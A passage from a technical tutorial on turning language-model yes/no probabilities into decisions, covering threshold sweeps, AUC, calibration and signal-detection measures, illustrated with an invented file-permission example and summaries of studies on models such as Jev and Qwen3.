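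Yoon and colleagues tested the tournament on judging whether sentences are grammatical and whether abstracts support claims about clinical trials. GPT-4o-mini reached AUCs of 0.928 on grammar and 0.883 on clinical claims, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 0.831 and 0.852. F1 scores also improved over direct questions, for example from 0.671 to 0.866 for Llama on grammar. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best round and cutoff on the evaluation data. They did not compare the tournament with token probabilities, so we don't know how much better or worse a logit readout would have done.

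A small set doesn't need ratings. AUC is the share of member–non-member pairs in the right order, so the experimenter can show the model all 16 such pairs from the eight files and count how often it picks the permitted file. Asking each pair in both orders takes 32 prompts, and a pair whose answer changes with the order counts as a tie. This gives the same result as a ranking if the model's choices are consistent, but a model can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

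The method has to compare files under the same instruction, so each question needs its own tournament. Elo ratings also have no natural zero. Adding 500 to all of them leaves every expected result unchanged, so the ratings would look the same whether the model would accept all eight files or none.

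## Sweeping and choosing a threshold

AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a program that acts on the scores has to use one. In a *threshold sweep*, the experimenter lowers the threshold from above the highest margin to below the lowest and counts the accepted options along the way. Thresholds between the same two neighbouring margins accept the same options, so the eight invented files have only nine *operating points*.

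| Threshold | Permitted files accepted | Forbidden files accepted | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 4 of 8 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 5 of 8 |
| 4.0 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 6 of 8 |
| 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 7 of 8 |
| 3.0 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 6 of 8 |
| 2.4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 7 of 8 |
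| 2.0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 5 of 8 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 4 of 8 |

Thresholds of 3.5 and 2.4 each classify seven of the eight files correctly. At 3.5 the assistant edits no forbidden files, but it refuses to edit style.css, which is permitted. At 2.4 it edits all four permitted files, but also export.py, which is forbidden. No threshold classifies all eight correctly, because excluding export.py requires a threshold above 3.1 and including style.css requires one no higher than 2.6. Since 3.5 and 2.4 are equally accurate, the choice between them depends on which error is worse.

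### The cost of each error

Suppose that accepting a forbidden file costs $c_{\text{FP}}$ and refusing a permitted one costs $c_{\text{FN}}$. The total cost at threshold $t$ is

$$C(t) = c_{\text{FP}}\,\text{FP}(t) + c_{\text{FN}}\,\text{FN}(t)$$

where $\text{FP}(t)$ and $\text{FN}(t)$ count the forbidden files accepted and the permitted files refused. The cost is $c_{\text{FN}}$ at 3.5 and $c_{\text{FP}}$ at 2.4. Whatever the two costs are, one of these thresholds is the cheapest, since every other row of the table has at least as many errors of both kinds as one of them. If an edit to export.py could break a colleague's work, 3.5 is the better choice. If someone reviews every edit anyway, a refusal may be the greater nuisance, which favours 2.4.

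It also helps to compare each threshold with accepting everything and accepting nothing. If a forbidden edit is four times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold of 2.4 is no better than refusing every edit, even though it is right about seven of the eight files. It allows one forbidden edit, and refusing everything causes four wrong refusals. A *decision curve* plots this comparison over a range of relative weights for the two errors.

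Summary measures have built-in weights for the two kinds of error. Accuracy weights them equally. F1 is 0.86 at a threshold of 3.5 and 0.89 at 2.4, so an experimenter who maximises F1 would choose 2.4 and let the assistant edit export.py without considering how much harm that edit might do.

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) shows how much the benefit of a threshold depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fourteen chat models answered multiple-choice questions, and an answer counted as an abstention if its probability was below the threshold. A correct answer earned one point and an abstention earned none. When a wrong answer lost one point, the threshold left Llama 3 70B's score at 56.8 out of 100, but when it lost two, the threshold raised the score from 35.2 to 46.5.

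If some errors matter more than others, the experimenter can weight them when choosing a threshold for the scores. For the models tested in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, this is safer than stating the weighting in the prompt and letting the model apply it. The paper told open models how likely an answer was to be correct and how likely it had to be before they should give it. When the stated requirement rose by 40 percentage points, the requirement that the OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 models actually applied rose by only 7 to 31 points, and for Tulu 3 it fell. Models followed the requirement somewhat better in an abstract version of the task with no question in the prompt. Weighting the errors afterwards also lets the experimenter change the weighting without running the model again.

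### Curves drawn from a sweep

Each row of the table is one point on the ROC curve. The threshold of 3.5 is at a false-positive rate of 0 and a true-positive rate of 0.75, and 2.4 is at 0.25 and 1. The slope between two points shows when it is worth lowering the threshold from one to the other. With $n_+$ members and $n_-$ non-members, it lowers the total cost when

$$\frac{\Delta\text{TPR}}{\Delta\text{FPR}} > \frac{n_-\,c_{\text{FP}}}{n_+\,c_{\text{FN}}}$$

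Lowering the threshold from 3.5 to 2.4 raises both rates by 0.25. With four files of each kind, that means one fewer wrong refusal and one more forbidden edit, so the lower threshold is better only if a wrong refusal does more harm than a forbidden edit. In a project with ten times as many forbidden files and the same rates, a wrong refusal would have to do more than ten times as much harm.

The precision–recall curve uses the same sweep. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, but it can raise or lower precision. For the eight files, precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.75, falls to 0.75 when export.py is included, rises to 0.80 with style.css and then declines to 0.50.

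An *exact-set curve* shows, for each threshold, the share of questions whose whole set is right. Each question has a range of thresholds that work for it, from just above the score of its highest-scoring non-member up to the score of its lowest-scoring member. If a non-member outscores a member, the range is empty. The curve counts only questions whose range includes the threshold, so its height can never exceed the share of questions with a perfect ranking.

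A single threshold may recover far fewer sets than are ranked perfectly, because the ranges of thresholds that work for different questions need not overlap. If style.css had a margin of 3.4 instead of 2.6, the ranking would be perfect, and any threshold above 3.1 and up to 3.4 would recover the set. If a second question had the same margins minus 4, its range would run from −0.9 to −0.6. Both questions would have an AUC of 1, but no single threshold could recover both sets. In Munot's sweep, the best single threshold recovered only 64 to 78 per cent of the lists that the decision models had ranked perfectly.

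When only a few false positives are tolerable, most of the ROC curve is irrelevant. The *partial AUC* measures only the area from a false-positive rate of 0 up to some limit $u$. Dividing it by $u$ gives the average true-positive rate over that range:

$$\text{pAUC}(u) = \frac{1}{u}\int_0^u \text{TPR}(f)\,df$$

For the eight files and a limit of 0.25, the partial AUC is 0.75. Two rankings with the same AUC can have very different partial AUCs. Both rankings in the previous section had an AUC of 0.75, but with the same limit, the one that put secrets.env first has a partial AUC of 0 and the other has 0.75.

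Random scores give a partial AUC of $u/2$, or 0.125 here, instead of 0.5. Some software rescales the result so that chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1, which changes the 0.75 for the eight files to 0.86. A report should state both the limit and the scale.

### When members are rare

The loss of precision in the earlier example with 40 forbidden files becomes much worse in a large project. Suppose that the rates at the threshold of 2.4 also hold in a project with 10,000 files, of which the user has permitted 100. The assistant accepts all 100, but also a quarter of the 9,900 forbidden files, which is 2,475. Only 100 of the 2,575 accepted files are permitted, a precision of 3.9 per cent. If $\pi$ is the share of members among all the options, the general formula is

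$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The assistant could accept every permitted file in this project and reach a precision of 90 per cent only if it accepted no more than 11 forbidden files. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent.

The threshold of 3.5 accepts none of the four forbidden files, but four files are too few to show that its false-positive rate is low. If the rate were 50 per cent, it would still reject all four one time in sixteen. As a rule of thumb, when none of $n$ non-members passes, the upper end of a 95 per cent interval for the false-positive rate is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would therefore take about 3,000 non-members with no errors, and more if many come from the same question and tend to have similar scores.

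### The Jev missing-answer study

The decision model Jev provides a real case in which good scores led to poor decisions. *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, a study from September 2026, gave Jev 100 sums such as 674 + 27 − 60, each with two menus of three candidate answers. One menu contained the correct answer and two wrong ones. The other contained three wrong ones. Every wrong answer was within 3 of the correct one. Jev judged each menu in three formats:

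- In the menu format, it chose among the three candidates and "None", and its answer was the most probable of the four.
- In the true/false format, it judged each candidate separately by choosing between two options, true and false. A candidate passed if true had a probability of at least 0.5.
- In the Boolean format, it judged each candidate with Jev's built-in yes/no question type, again with a threshold of 0.5. The requests were identical to those in the true/false format except for the field that names the question type.

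In the last two formats, a menu counted as correct only if all three judgments were. The study then tuned a threshold for each format on 20 other sums and applied it to the original 100. The table shows how many of the 100 menus of each kind were judged correctly.

| Format | Default rule: answer present | Default rule: answer missing | Tuned threshold | Tuned: answer present | Tuned: answer missing |
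|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | 99 | 7 | 0.03 for None | 97 | 79 |
| True/false | 61 | 27 | 0.74 | 86 | 90 |
| Boolean | 97 | 99 | 0.50 | 97 | 99 |

The figures in the first section, an AUC of 0.985 and 88 correct menus out of 200, come from the true/false format with its default threshold. Jev usually scored correct candidates above wrong ones, but it also gave many wrong candidates more than 0.5. It accepted more than one candidate in 55 of the 200 menus, compared with 3 in the Boolean format. Raising the threshold to 0.74 doubled the number of correct menus to 176 without changing the scores or their ranking.

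In the menu format, Jev almost always picked the correct answer when it was there, but it rejected only 7 per cent of the menus without one. The probability of None still tended to be higher when the answer was missing, but it was seldom high enough for None to be chosen. The tuned rule rejects a menu whenever None has a probability of at least 0.03, and otherwise picks the most probable candidate. This raised correct rejections from 7 to 79 per cent and kept 97 per cent accuracy when the answer was present.

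Any claim about what Jev can do should take the question type into account. For the sum above, whose answer is 641, Jev accepted 639 in the menu and true/false formats but rejected it in the Boolean format. The menu results alone might suggest that Jev could not do the sums well enough to detect a missing answer, but the Boolean results show that it could.

Several checks narrow down the cause. When the prompt supplied the result of the sum, Jev got every menu right in all three formats, so it could match a known number against the candidates. In one test, it rejected 66 per cent of the menus that lacked the correct answer when the sum had one operation, but only 4 per cent when it had two. Calling the last option "Other" or "None of the above" made almost no difference. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model much smaller than today's leading systems, made no errors on the menus when it could reason first.

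The Boolean format is not always best. When the wrong candidates in a set of stock-keeping problems were moved from within 5 of the answer to about 200 away, menu rejections rose from 20 to 88 per cent, while the Boolean score fell from 100 to 84 per cent. With sums of five operations, the Boolean format got 58 per cent of the menus right when the answer was present and 66 per cent when it was missing.

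The tuned thresholds also differed between tasks. The best threshold for None was 0.03 for sums and purchase totals, 0.09 for counting and 0.13 for calculations with times. For purchase totals, tuning raised correct rejections from 24 to 79 per cent but lowered accuracy from 94 to 86 per cent on menus that contained an answer.

The tuned threshold is an improvement only if the answer is missing often enough in practice. The study tuned its thresholds on equal numbers of menus with and without the answer. If the published rates hold for other mixtures, the tuned threshold gets more decisions right on purchase totals once about 13 per cent of menus lack an answer, and on the simple sums once 3 per cent do.

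### Choosing the threshold on separate questions

The missing-answer study chose its thresholds on one group of problems and tested them on another. Choosing and testing on the same options exaggerates how well a threshold works, because the sweep picks whichever value happens to work best on those options.

If the scores for the eight files were random, any threshold fixed in advance would get four files right on average. The best threshold chosen after seeing the gold labels would get 5.3 right on average, and it would get at least seven right in 8 of the 70 possible orders of members and non-members (11 per cent). Seven out of eight at the best threshold is therefore weaker evidence than the same result at a threshold fixed in advance.

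The split should keep each question's options together, for the same reason that the bootstrap resamples whole questions. If there are too few questions to set some aside, the experimenter can use cross-validation. This divides the questions into groups, chooses a threshold on all groups but one, tests it on the remaining group, and repeats until every group has been tested. With only one question, as in the eight-file example, the experimenter has nothing to hold out and has to write more questions.

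The same rule applies to every other choice made by looking at the results, such as the wording of the prompt. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used Jev to detect failures in other models' behaviour, including flattery, deception and leaks of private information, and compared one generic question with questions written for each benchmark. When the best specific question was chosen on half of the cases and tested on the other half, it improved the AUC over the generic question by a median of 0.006. Choosing it on the test cases would have added another 0.008 to the measured improvement, more than the 0.006 gained on held-out cases.

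### How many labelled examples a threshold needs

Choosing a threshold can take few labels because it is only one number. In Plaut and colleagues' 2024 study, a threshold chosen on 20 random questions worked almost as well as one chosen on half of all the questions. Ten questions gave much worse results, although still better than no threshold. The models in that study are now old, but Guo and colleagues found a similar result more recently. Ten labelled cases per benchmark raised the median F1 from 0.706 at the default threshold of 0.5 to 0.793. A cross-validated threshold that used many more labelled cases reached 0.822.

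Those gains depended on where the labels came from. The default threshold was about as good as a tuned one on benchmarks whose labels came directly from a known answer or from a scorer that researchers had checked against human judgments. Tuning with very few labels can replace a good threshold with a worse one, and on these benchmarks, tuning on ten cases lowered F1 by 0.025.

Tuning the threshold helps most when the default is far from the best value. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) asked Jev whether passages from online terms of service contained each of eight kinds of unfair clause. Using a separate threshold for each kind, chosen on 1,000 other examples, raised F1 from 0.499 to 0.748. On a task with 28 emotions, tuning raised F1 from 0.243 to 0.353, with a median threshold of 0.86. Across these two tasks and a third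 multi-label task, Jev's average probability for yes was 0.209, but the true answer was yes only 4.1 per cent of the time.

Tuning made no difference in another task, identifying void clauses in German consumer contracts. The best threshold on the 1,000 examples was again 0.5, and F1 stayed at 0.204. Deußer and colleagues attribute the low score to the ranking, which had an AUC of 0.784. Not every tuned threshold worked on new data. For Qwen3.8-27B, a threshold tuned to detect attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules lowered F1 from 0.743 to 0.726.

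The number of labels needed therefore depends on what the threshold is for. Twenty questions may be enough to find one that balances common errors, because accuracy often changes little near the best threshold. Twenty are too few for a very low false-positive rate, because a few of the highest-scoring non-members then determine the threshold. With 100 non-members in the development set, for example, a 1 per cent target puts the threshold just above their second-highest score, which could easily be different in another sample.

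### Calibration and ranking

Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, whereas ranking depends only on their order. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every wrong one, which ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated. Conversely, if half the options are members, a model that gives every option 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

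The two properties can also improve separately. Across the 14 models in Plaut and colleagues' study, more accurate models also had higher AUCs for separating their right answers from their wrong ones (correlation 0.83). Accuracy had no clear relation to calibration error (correlation −0.21, which could be chance with 14 models).

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, found a similar separation between ranking and calibration on 31 tabular datasets from fields such as medicine and finance. GPT-4o-mini had a median AUC of 0.72, but its median calibration error was 24 percentage points. On many datasets its probabilities were consistently too high or too low across the whole range, but their order was still informative. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models often identified the features that mattered but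 misjudged how common the outcome was.

If the order is good and only the scale is wrong, a simple correction can help. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to labelled examples and replaces each probability by

$$p'(x) = \sigma(a\,m(x) + b), \qquad a > 0$$

where $m(x)$ is the margin. The slope $a$ spreads the margins out or squeezes them together, and $b$ moves them all up or down. Since $a$ is positive, the order and the AUC stay the same. A threshold of 0.5 on the corrected probability is equivalent to a threshold of $-b/a$ on the original margin.

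With $a = 1$ and $b = -3$, chosen for illustration, the corrected probabilities of the eight files range from 0.89 for report.py to 0.09 for secrets.env. Their sum drops from 7.2 to 3.9, close to the actual number of permitted files, which is four.

*Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this correction on Jev's judgments of whether a passage answers a search query. Jev gave some passages a probability above 0.9, but human assessors had judged only 66 per cent of them relevant. The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ on 2,257 judged query-passage pairs from a 2019 collection, and the same values removed much of the error on a 2021 collection with different queries and passages.

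*Isotonic regression* is more flexible and can fit any non-decreasing step function. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), it cut Jev's calibration error on a calibration holdout from 12.35 to 0.77 percentage points. The error has to be measured on examples that weren't used for fitting, because the function can follow the fitting data so closely that the error there is almost zero. Its flat steps also create ties, which can change the AUC slightly.

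The advantage of calibrated probabilities is that costs alone determine the threshold. Accepting an option with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{FP}}$, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{FN}}$. Accepting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}}$$

If a wrong refusal has a penalty of 1 and a forbidden edit has a penalty of 4, the threshold is a probability of 0.8. With the uncorrected probabilities of the eight files, this threshold accepts every file except secrets.env, for a total penalty of 12. With the corrected probabilities, it accepts only report.py, for a total penalty of 3. The threshold of 3.5 from the sweep has a total penalty of 1, but it was chosen using the gold labels.

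Calibrated probabilities can also be used to set a separate cut-off for each query. Zhuang and colleagues used them to estimate how many of the top passages to return for each query to get the highest F1. This gave an F1 of 0.638 for Jev, about the same as a single threshold tuned on the 2019 data (0.630) and well above always returning ten passages (0.506). The method needed labels to fit the correction, but it didn't need a separate search for a threshold.

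A threshold tuned for F1 is little evidence about calibration. For calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1, so it is never above 0.5. Guo and colleagues note that calibrated probabilities would have a best threshold of about 0.42 on their benchmarks, where the median best threshold was 0.35.

Calibration also depends on the mix of options. Guo and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities were well calibrated across all the benchmarks pooled together, with an error of 4.7 percentage points. Within single benchmarks, the median error was 16.8 points, compared with the 7.4 expected from sampling error alone. Jev's average probability differed from the true share of failures by a median of 12.5 points. It was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, and pooling hid this. The ranking within benchmarks was still good, with a median AUC of 0.905.

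If only the share of members changes, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, and members and non-members otherwise score as before, a calibrated margin needs a simple adjustment:

$$m' = m + \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Going from a set with 50 per cent members to one with 1 per cent lowers every calibrated margin by 4.6. The share of members in the new set is often unknown, and estimating it from the scores is risky. When Guo and colleagues estimated it with a standard method that uses no labels, F1 fell from 0.706 to between 0.571 and 0.690.

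### Operating points from stated and token probabilities

A sweep can only use thresholds that fall between distinct scores. Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, compared two sources of scores on 11 yes/no classification datasets combined. Three models wrote out a probability as a number. For one of them, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers also read the probability of the token that expressed its decision.

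The written probabilities took only 16 to 23 distinct values, mostly ending in 0 or 5, while Qwen's token probabilities took 41,671. To measure how this affects the choice of threshold, Beyazit and colleagues divided the range of each error rate into equal cells and looked for the smallest cell width at which every cell contained an operating point.

| Score | Distinct values | Cell width, precision | Cell width, recall | Cell width, false-positive rate |
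|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.0 Sonnet, written | 16 | 0.080 | 0.450 | 0.191 |
| Nova Pro 1.0, written | 23 | 0.085 | 0.424 | 0.270 |
| Qwen, written | 21 | 0.128 | 0.219 | 0.194 |
| Qwen, token probability | 41,671 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

With cells 0.19 wide or more, an experimenter who wants a false-positive rate of 5 per cent may find no written probability that comes close. The token probabilities offer much finer control, although their cells are still wider than the number of values would suggest, because many of the values crowd together. (The paper's printed formula for the false-positive rate divides by the accepted options instead of by all the non-members, which would give one minus the precision. The two columns differ so much that the calculation itself probably used the correct formula.)

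The written and token curves for Qwen had similar shapes, so the written numbers contained useful but coarse information. Asking for more precision through more detailed instructions raised the number of distinct values in Qwen's written probabilities from 28 to 179, but lowered the AUC from 0.792 to 0.663.

Beyazit and colleagues also added small random amounts to the written probabilities, which increased the number of distinct values from 15 to 18,673. If the noise is too small to reorder different values, it only breaks ties, so a system can accept, say, a random half of the options that share a score of 0.95. Averaging 20 written probabilities for each case gave 2,291 distinct values and raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.73 to 0.78, but required 20 times as many model calls.

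## Telling a poor ranking from a misplaced threshold

When a model gets many verdicts wrong, its margins may rank the options poorly, or they may rank them well but the threshold is in the wrong place. Moving the threshold fixes only the second problem. *Signal-detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people decide from uncertain evidence, measures the two separately.

### Sensitivity and criterion

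The theory assumes that each case supplies some amount of evidence and that the observer says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. In a logit readout, the evidence is the margin. The *hit rate* $H$ and the *false-alarm rate* $FA$ are other names for the true-positive and false-positive rates. If the margins of members and non-members follow two normal distributions with the same spread, then

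$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The *sensitivity* $d'$ is the distance between the means of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The *criterion* $c$ is the distance from the midpoint between those means to the threshold. A model is conservative, meaning it tends to classify options as Out, when $c$ is positive, and permissive when $c$ is negative.

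A single accuracy figure mixes the two. The table shows two invented models tested on equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.012 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 1.27 | 0.84 |

Model A already has the best threshold, so it can improve only by ranking the options better. Model B ranks the options much better than Model A but accepts too few of them, and a lower threshold would raise its accuracy by 15 points.

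*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a software tool when it should. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have ($c = 0.76$), while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have ($c = -0.64$).

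The sign of $c$ depends on which answer counts as yes. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to refusals and counts refusing an unsafe request as a hit. A low $c$ there means the model refuses readily, so a cautious assistant has a low $c$ in that study but would have a high $c$ in a study where yes means acting.

### When every answer is the same

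The formulas fail for the eight invented files because the model printed In for all of them, which makes both rates 1, and $z(1)$ is infinite. The usual remedy, the *log-linear correction*, adds half a case to the number accepted and one case to the total. Both rates become 4.5/5 = 0.9, so $d' = 0$ and $c = -1.28$. The model's margins have an AUC of 0.9375, but this $d'$ makes it appear unable to tell the files apart.

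Sensitivity therefore has to come from the margins. Laubrock uses

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

which gives about 2.2 for the eight files. He needed a measure of this kind because the models gave the same answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts in 23 of his 36 main conditions.

The same assumptions give an estimate of the accuracy that a better threshold could achieve. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the best threshold is at the midpoint, and accuracy there is

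$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z(\text{AUC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For the eight files this is 0.86, close to the seven out of eight (0.875) that the sweep found.

The assumption of equal spread is often wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by plotting $z(H)$ against $z(FA)$ across thresholds. Equal spreads would give a line with a slope of 1, but the slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions. He compared the log-probabilities of whole right answers with those of whole wrong answers, so the slopes for In and Out margins may differ.

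When the spreads are unequal, the $d'$ computed from a hit rate and a false-alarm rate changes with the threshold, even if the ranking stays the same. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B training that shifted its threshold, then tested it on QuestBench, where the model judges whether a problem contains enough information to solve it. The model's $d'$ rose by 0.72, which looks like a large gain in ability, but its AUC fell by 0.012. AUC needs no assumption about the spreads, so it is the safer measure of ranking.

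### A model that always said YES

The logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues is a clear case of a misplaced threshold. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions. Each prompt listed some premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. The 600 valid conclusions came from 30 logical structures, each written on 20 topics. Of the 600 invalid ones, 527 reversed the claim of a valid conclusion, 46 replaced one thing with another from the premises, and 27 swapped two parts of the sentence.

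The model also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions, which the researchers had generated using fixed rules. Changing the order of YES and NO in the prompt made no difference. When the researchers negated the question, so that YES became the right answer for invalid conclusions, accuracy fell to 38 per cent. The model now answered NO 40 times, but 32 of those answers were for invalid conclusions.

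The margins ranked the conclusions well, with an AUC of 0.887, but every margin was positive. Villuri and colleagues measured the *offset*, the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins, and got 4.6. The offset for the eight files is about 2.1, which is also enough to put every margin above zero.

If the errors come from a misplaced threshold, moving it should correct them. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold by cross-validation, holding out one logical structure at a time. With a threshold of about 2.93, accuracy rose from 50 to 81.0 per cent, close to the 80 per cent that the formula above gives from the AUC alone. The probe on the hidden states classified 89.8 per cent of the conclusions correctly. Moving the threshold therefore closed 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe.

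### Centring without labels

Fitting a threshold takes labelled examples, but *median-centring* needs only the share of options that are members. If half the options are members, the experimenter sets the threshold at the median margin, so that the model accepts half of them. For Qwen3-0.6B this gave 81.0 per cent, the same as the fitted threshold.

The median margin of the eight files is 2.85, halfway between export.py (3.1) and style.css (2.6). This threshold accepts report.py, charts.py, tables.py and export.py, so it gets six of the eight files right, compared with seven at the best threshold. Median-centring can't reach seven here because it accepts exactly four files, and one of the top four is forbidden.

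Setting the threshold at the median margin can do badly if the assumed share of permitted files is wrong. In the earlier version of the project with 4 permitted and 40 forbidden files, the median margin is 2.2, and a threshold there accepts 24 files, 20 of them forbidden.

Villuri and colleagues also tried *content-free calibration*, which uses no real cases. It replaces the content with a meaningless placeholder, measures the margin, and subtracts it from the real margins. This raised accuracy only to 55.9 per cent, and the estimated correction varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. The model's lean towards YES evidently depended on having real premises and conclusions in the prompt.

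A threshold correction may also fail to carry over when the question is reworded. A threshold fitted on one phrasing gave 77 to 83 per cent accuracy on another with a similar offset, but only 63 to 75 per cent when the offsets differed by two standard deviations. Anyone who changes the prompt therefore has to estimate the offset again.

### Worked examples and reasoning

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as moving the threshold. On 1,120 of the conclusions, the offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01 and accuracy rose from 50 to 81.9 per cent, while the AUC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples reordered some conclusions (the margins with and without them had a rank correlation of 0.79), but the new order was barely better. A researcher who saw only the accuracy might have concluded that the examples had taught the model to check a deduction.

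Examples can improve a ranking in other tasks. Laubrock put 16 correctly labelled texts before each text a model had to classify as human or AI. Sensitivity rose reliably in 8 of 11 conditions with short chat messages and in 4 of 6 with textbook summaries. He suggests that the examples showed the models which features of a text go with which label. To find out what a set of examples has done, the experimenter has to compare both the AUC and the offset before and after adding them.

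When Qwen3-0.6B wrote up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before it answered, its accuracy on the logic task reached 90.2 per cent. No threshold on the margins from its immediate answers came near this, so the model probably used the reasoning to do some of the checking that it had not done when it answered immediately.

### Larger models and other prompts

The two larger Qwen3 models did not have this offset.

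| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| AUC of the margins | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model already reached 94.3 per cent under forced choice with the threshold at zero, so the fitted threshold added nothing. Villuri and colleagues describe the correction as raising the model from 85 to 94 per cent, but the gain came from reading the margins, which avoided the replies without a verdict.

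To see how much the prompt matters, the researchers ran five models with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations whose labels had an everyday meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the offset moved away from zero in either direction (rank correlation −0.93). Once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance however good the ranking was. Accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the AUC, depending on the model. For the 4B model, fitting the threshold cut the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 10.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

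An offset therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. In Laubrock's study, the base version of OLMo 2 classified 89 per cent of the short chat messages as AI-written when the answer options were in one order, and none when the order was reversed. An ideal judge told that 80 per cent of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20 per cent, should shift its log-odds by $\log 16$, or 2.77, for every text. When the models were told this, the base models shifted by less and most of the post-trained ones by more.

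The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of 2.6 on the logic task and answered YES to nearly everything, so post-training did not create the offset.

The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters, such as B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that does not. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margins had an AUC of 0.03, an almost perfect ranking in reverse. Fitting a threshold left accuracy at about 50 per cent. The model evidently separated the conclusions correctly but attached the letters the wrong way round. Laubrock's reversed rankings need a different explanation, since his models answered with the German words for "human" and "AI".

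### Plausibility and the maze

A model can get a high AUC in the logic task without checking the deduction, because some invalid conclusions are implausible on their own. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on prompts without the premises, and it still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. Shuffling the premises between problems gave 0.828. Without the premises, conclusions made invalid by a negation were easy to detect (0.933), but those in which two things had exchanged roles were not (0.592). With the premises, the probe reached 0.915 on the exchanged-role conclusions. They ran these controls only on the probe, so we don't know how much of the margins' AUC of 0.887 depends on the premises.

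A maze task removes the problem. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model must classify a stated final position as right or wrong. Every wrong position is the correct endpoint of some other path, so the position alone doesn't show whether it is right, and a probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

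| Path length | AUC of the margins | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the longer paths, the output and the hidden states contained almost no recoverable information about the correct answer. The all-YES answers looked just like those in the logic task, but here the model had failed to work out the position. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did better, with 52.5 per cent of its answers correct and an AUC of 0.799 for its margins. A fitted threshold raised its accuracy to 70.9 per cent.

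All this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters and from synthetic tasks in English. The smallest model had the largest offset, so large current models may seldom have offsets of this size on similar questions. They could still have them on harder or more ambiguous questions, but this would have to be measured.

### A procedure for diagnosis

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers can be uninformative: the threshold is off (*miscalibration*), the hidden states contain the verdict but the margins do not (*concealment*), or neither contains it (*absence*). The three differ in what should help. The diagnosis below also covers reversed rankings.

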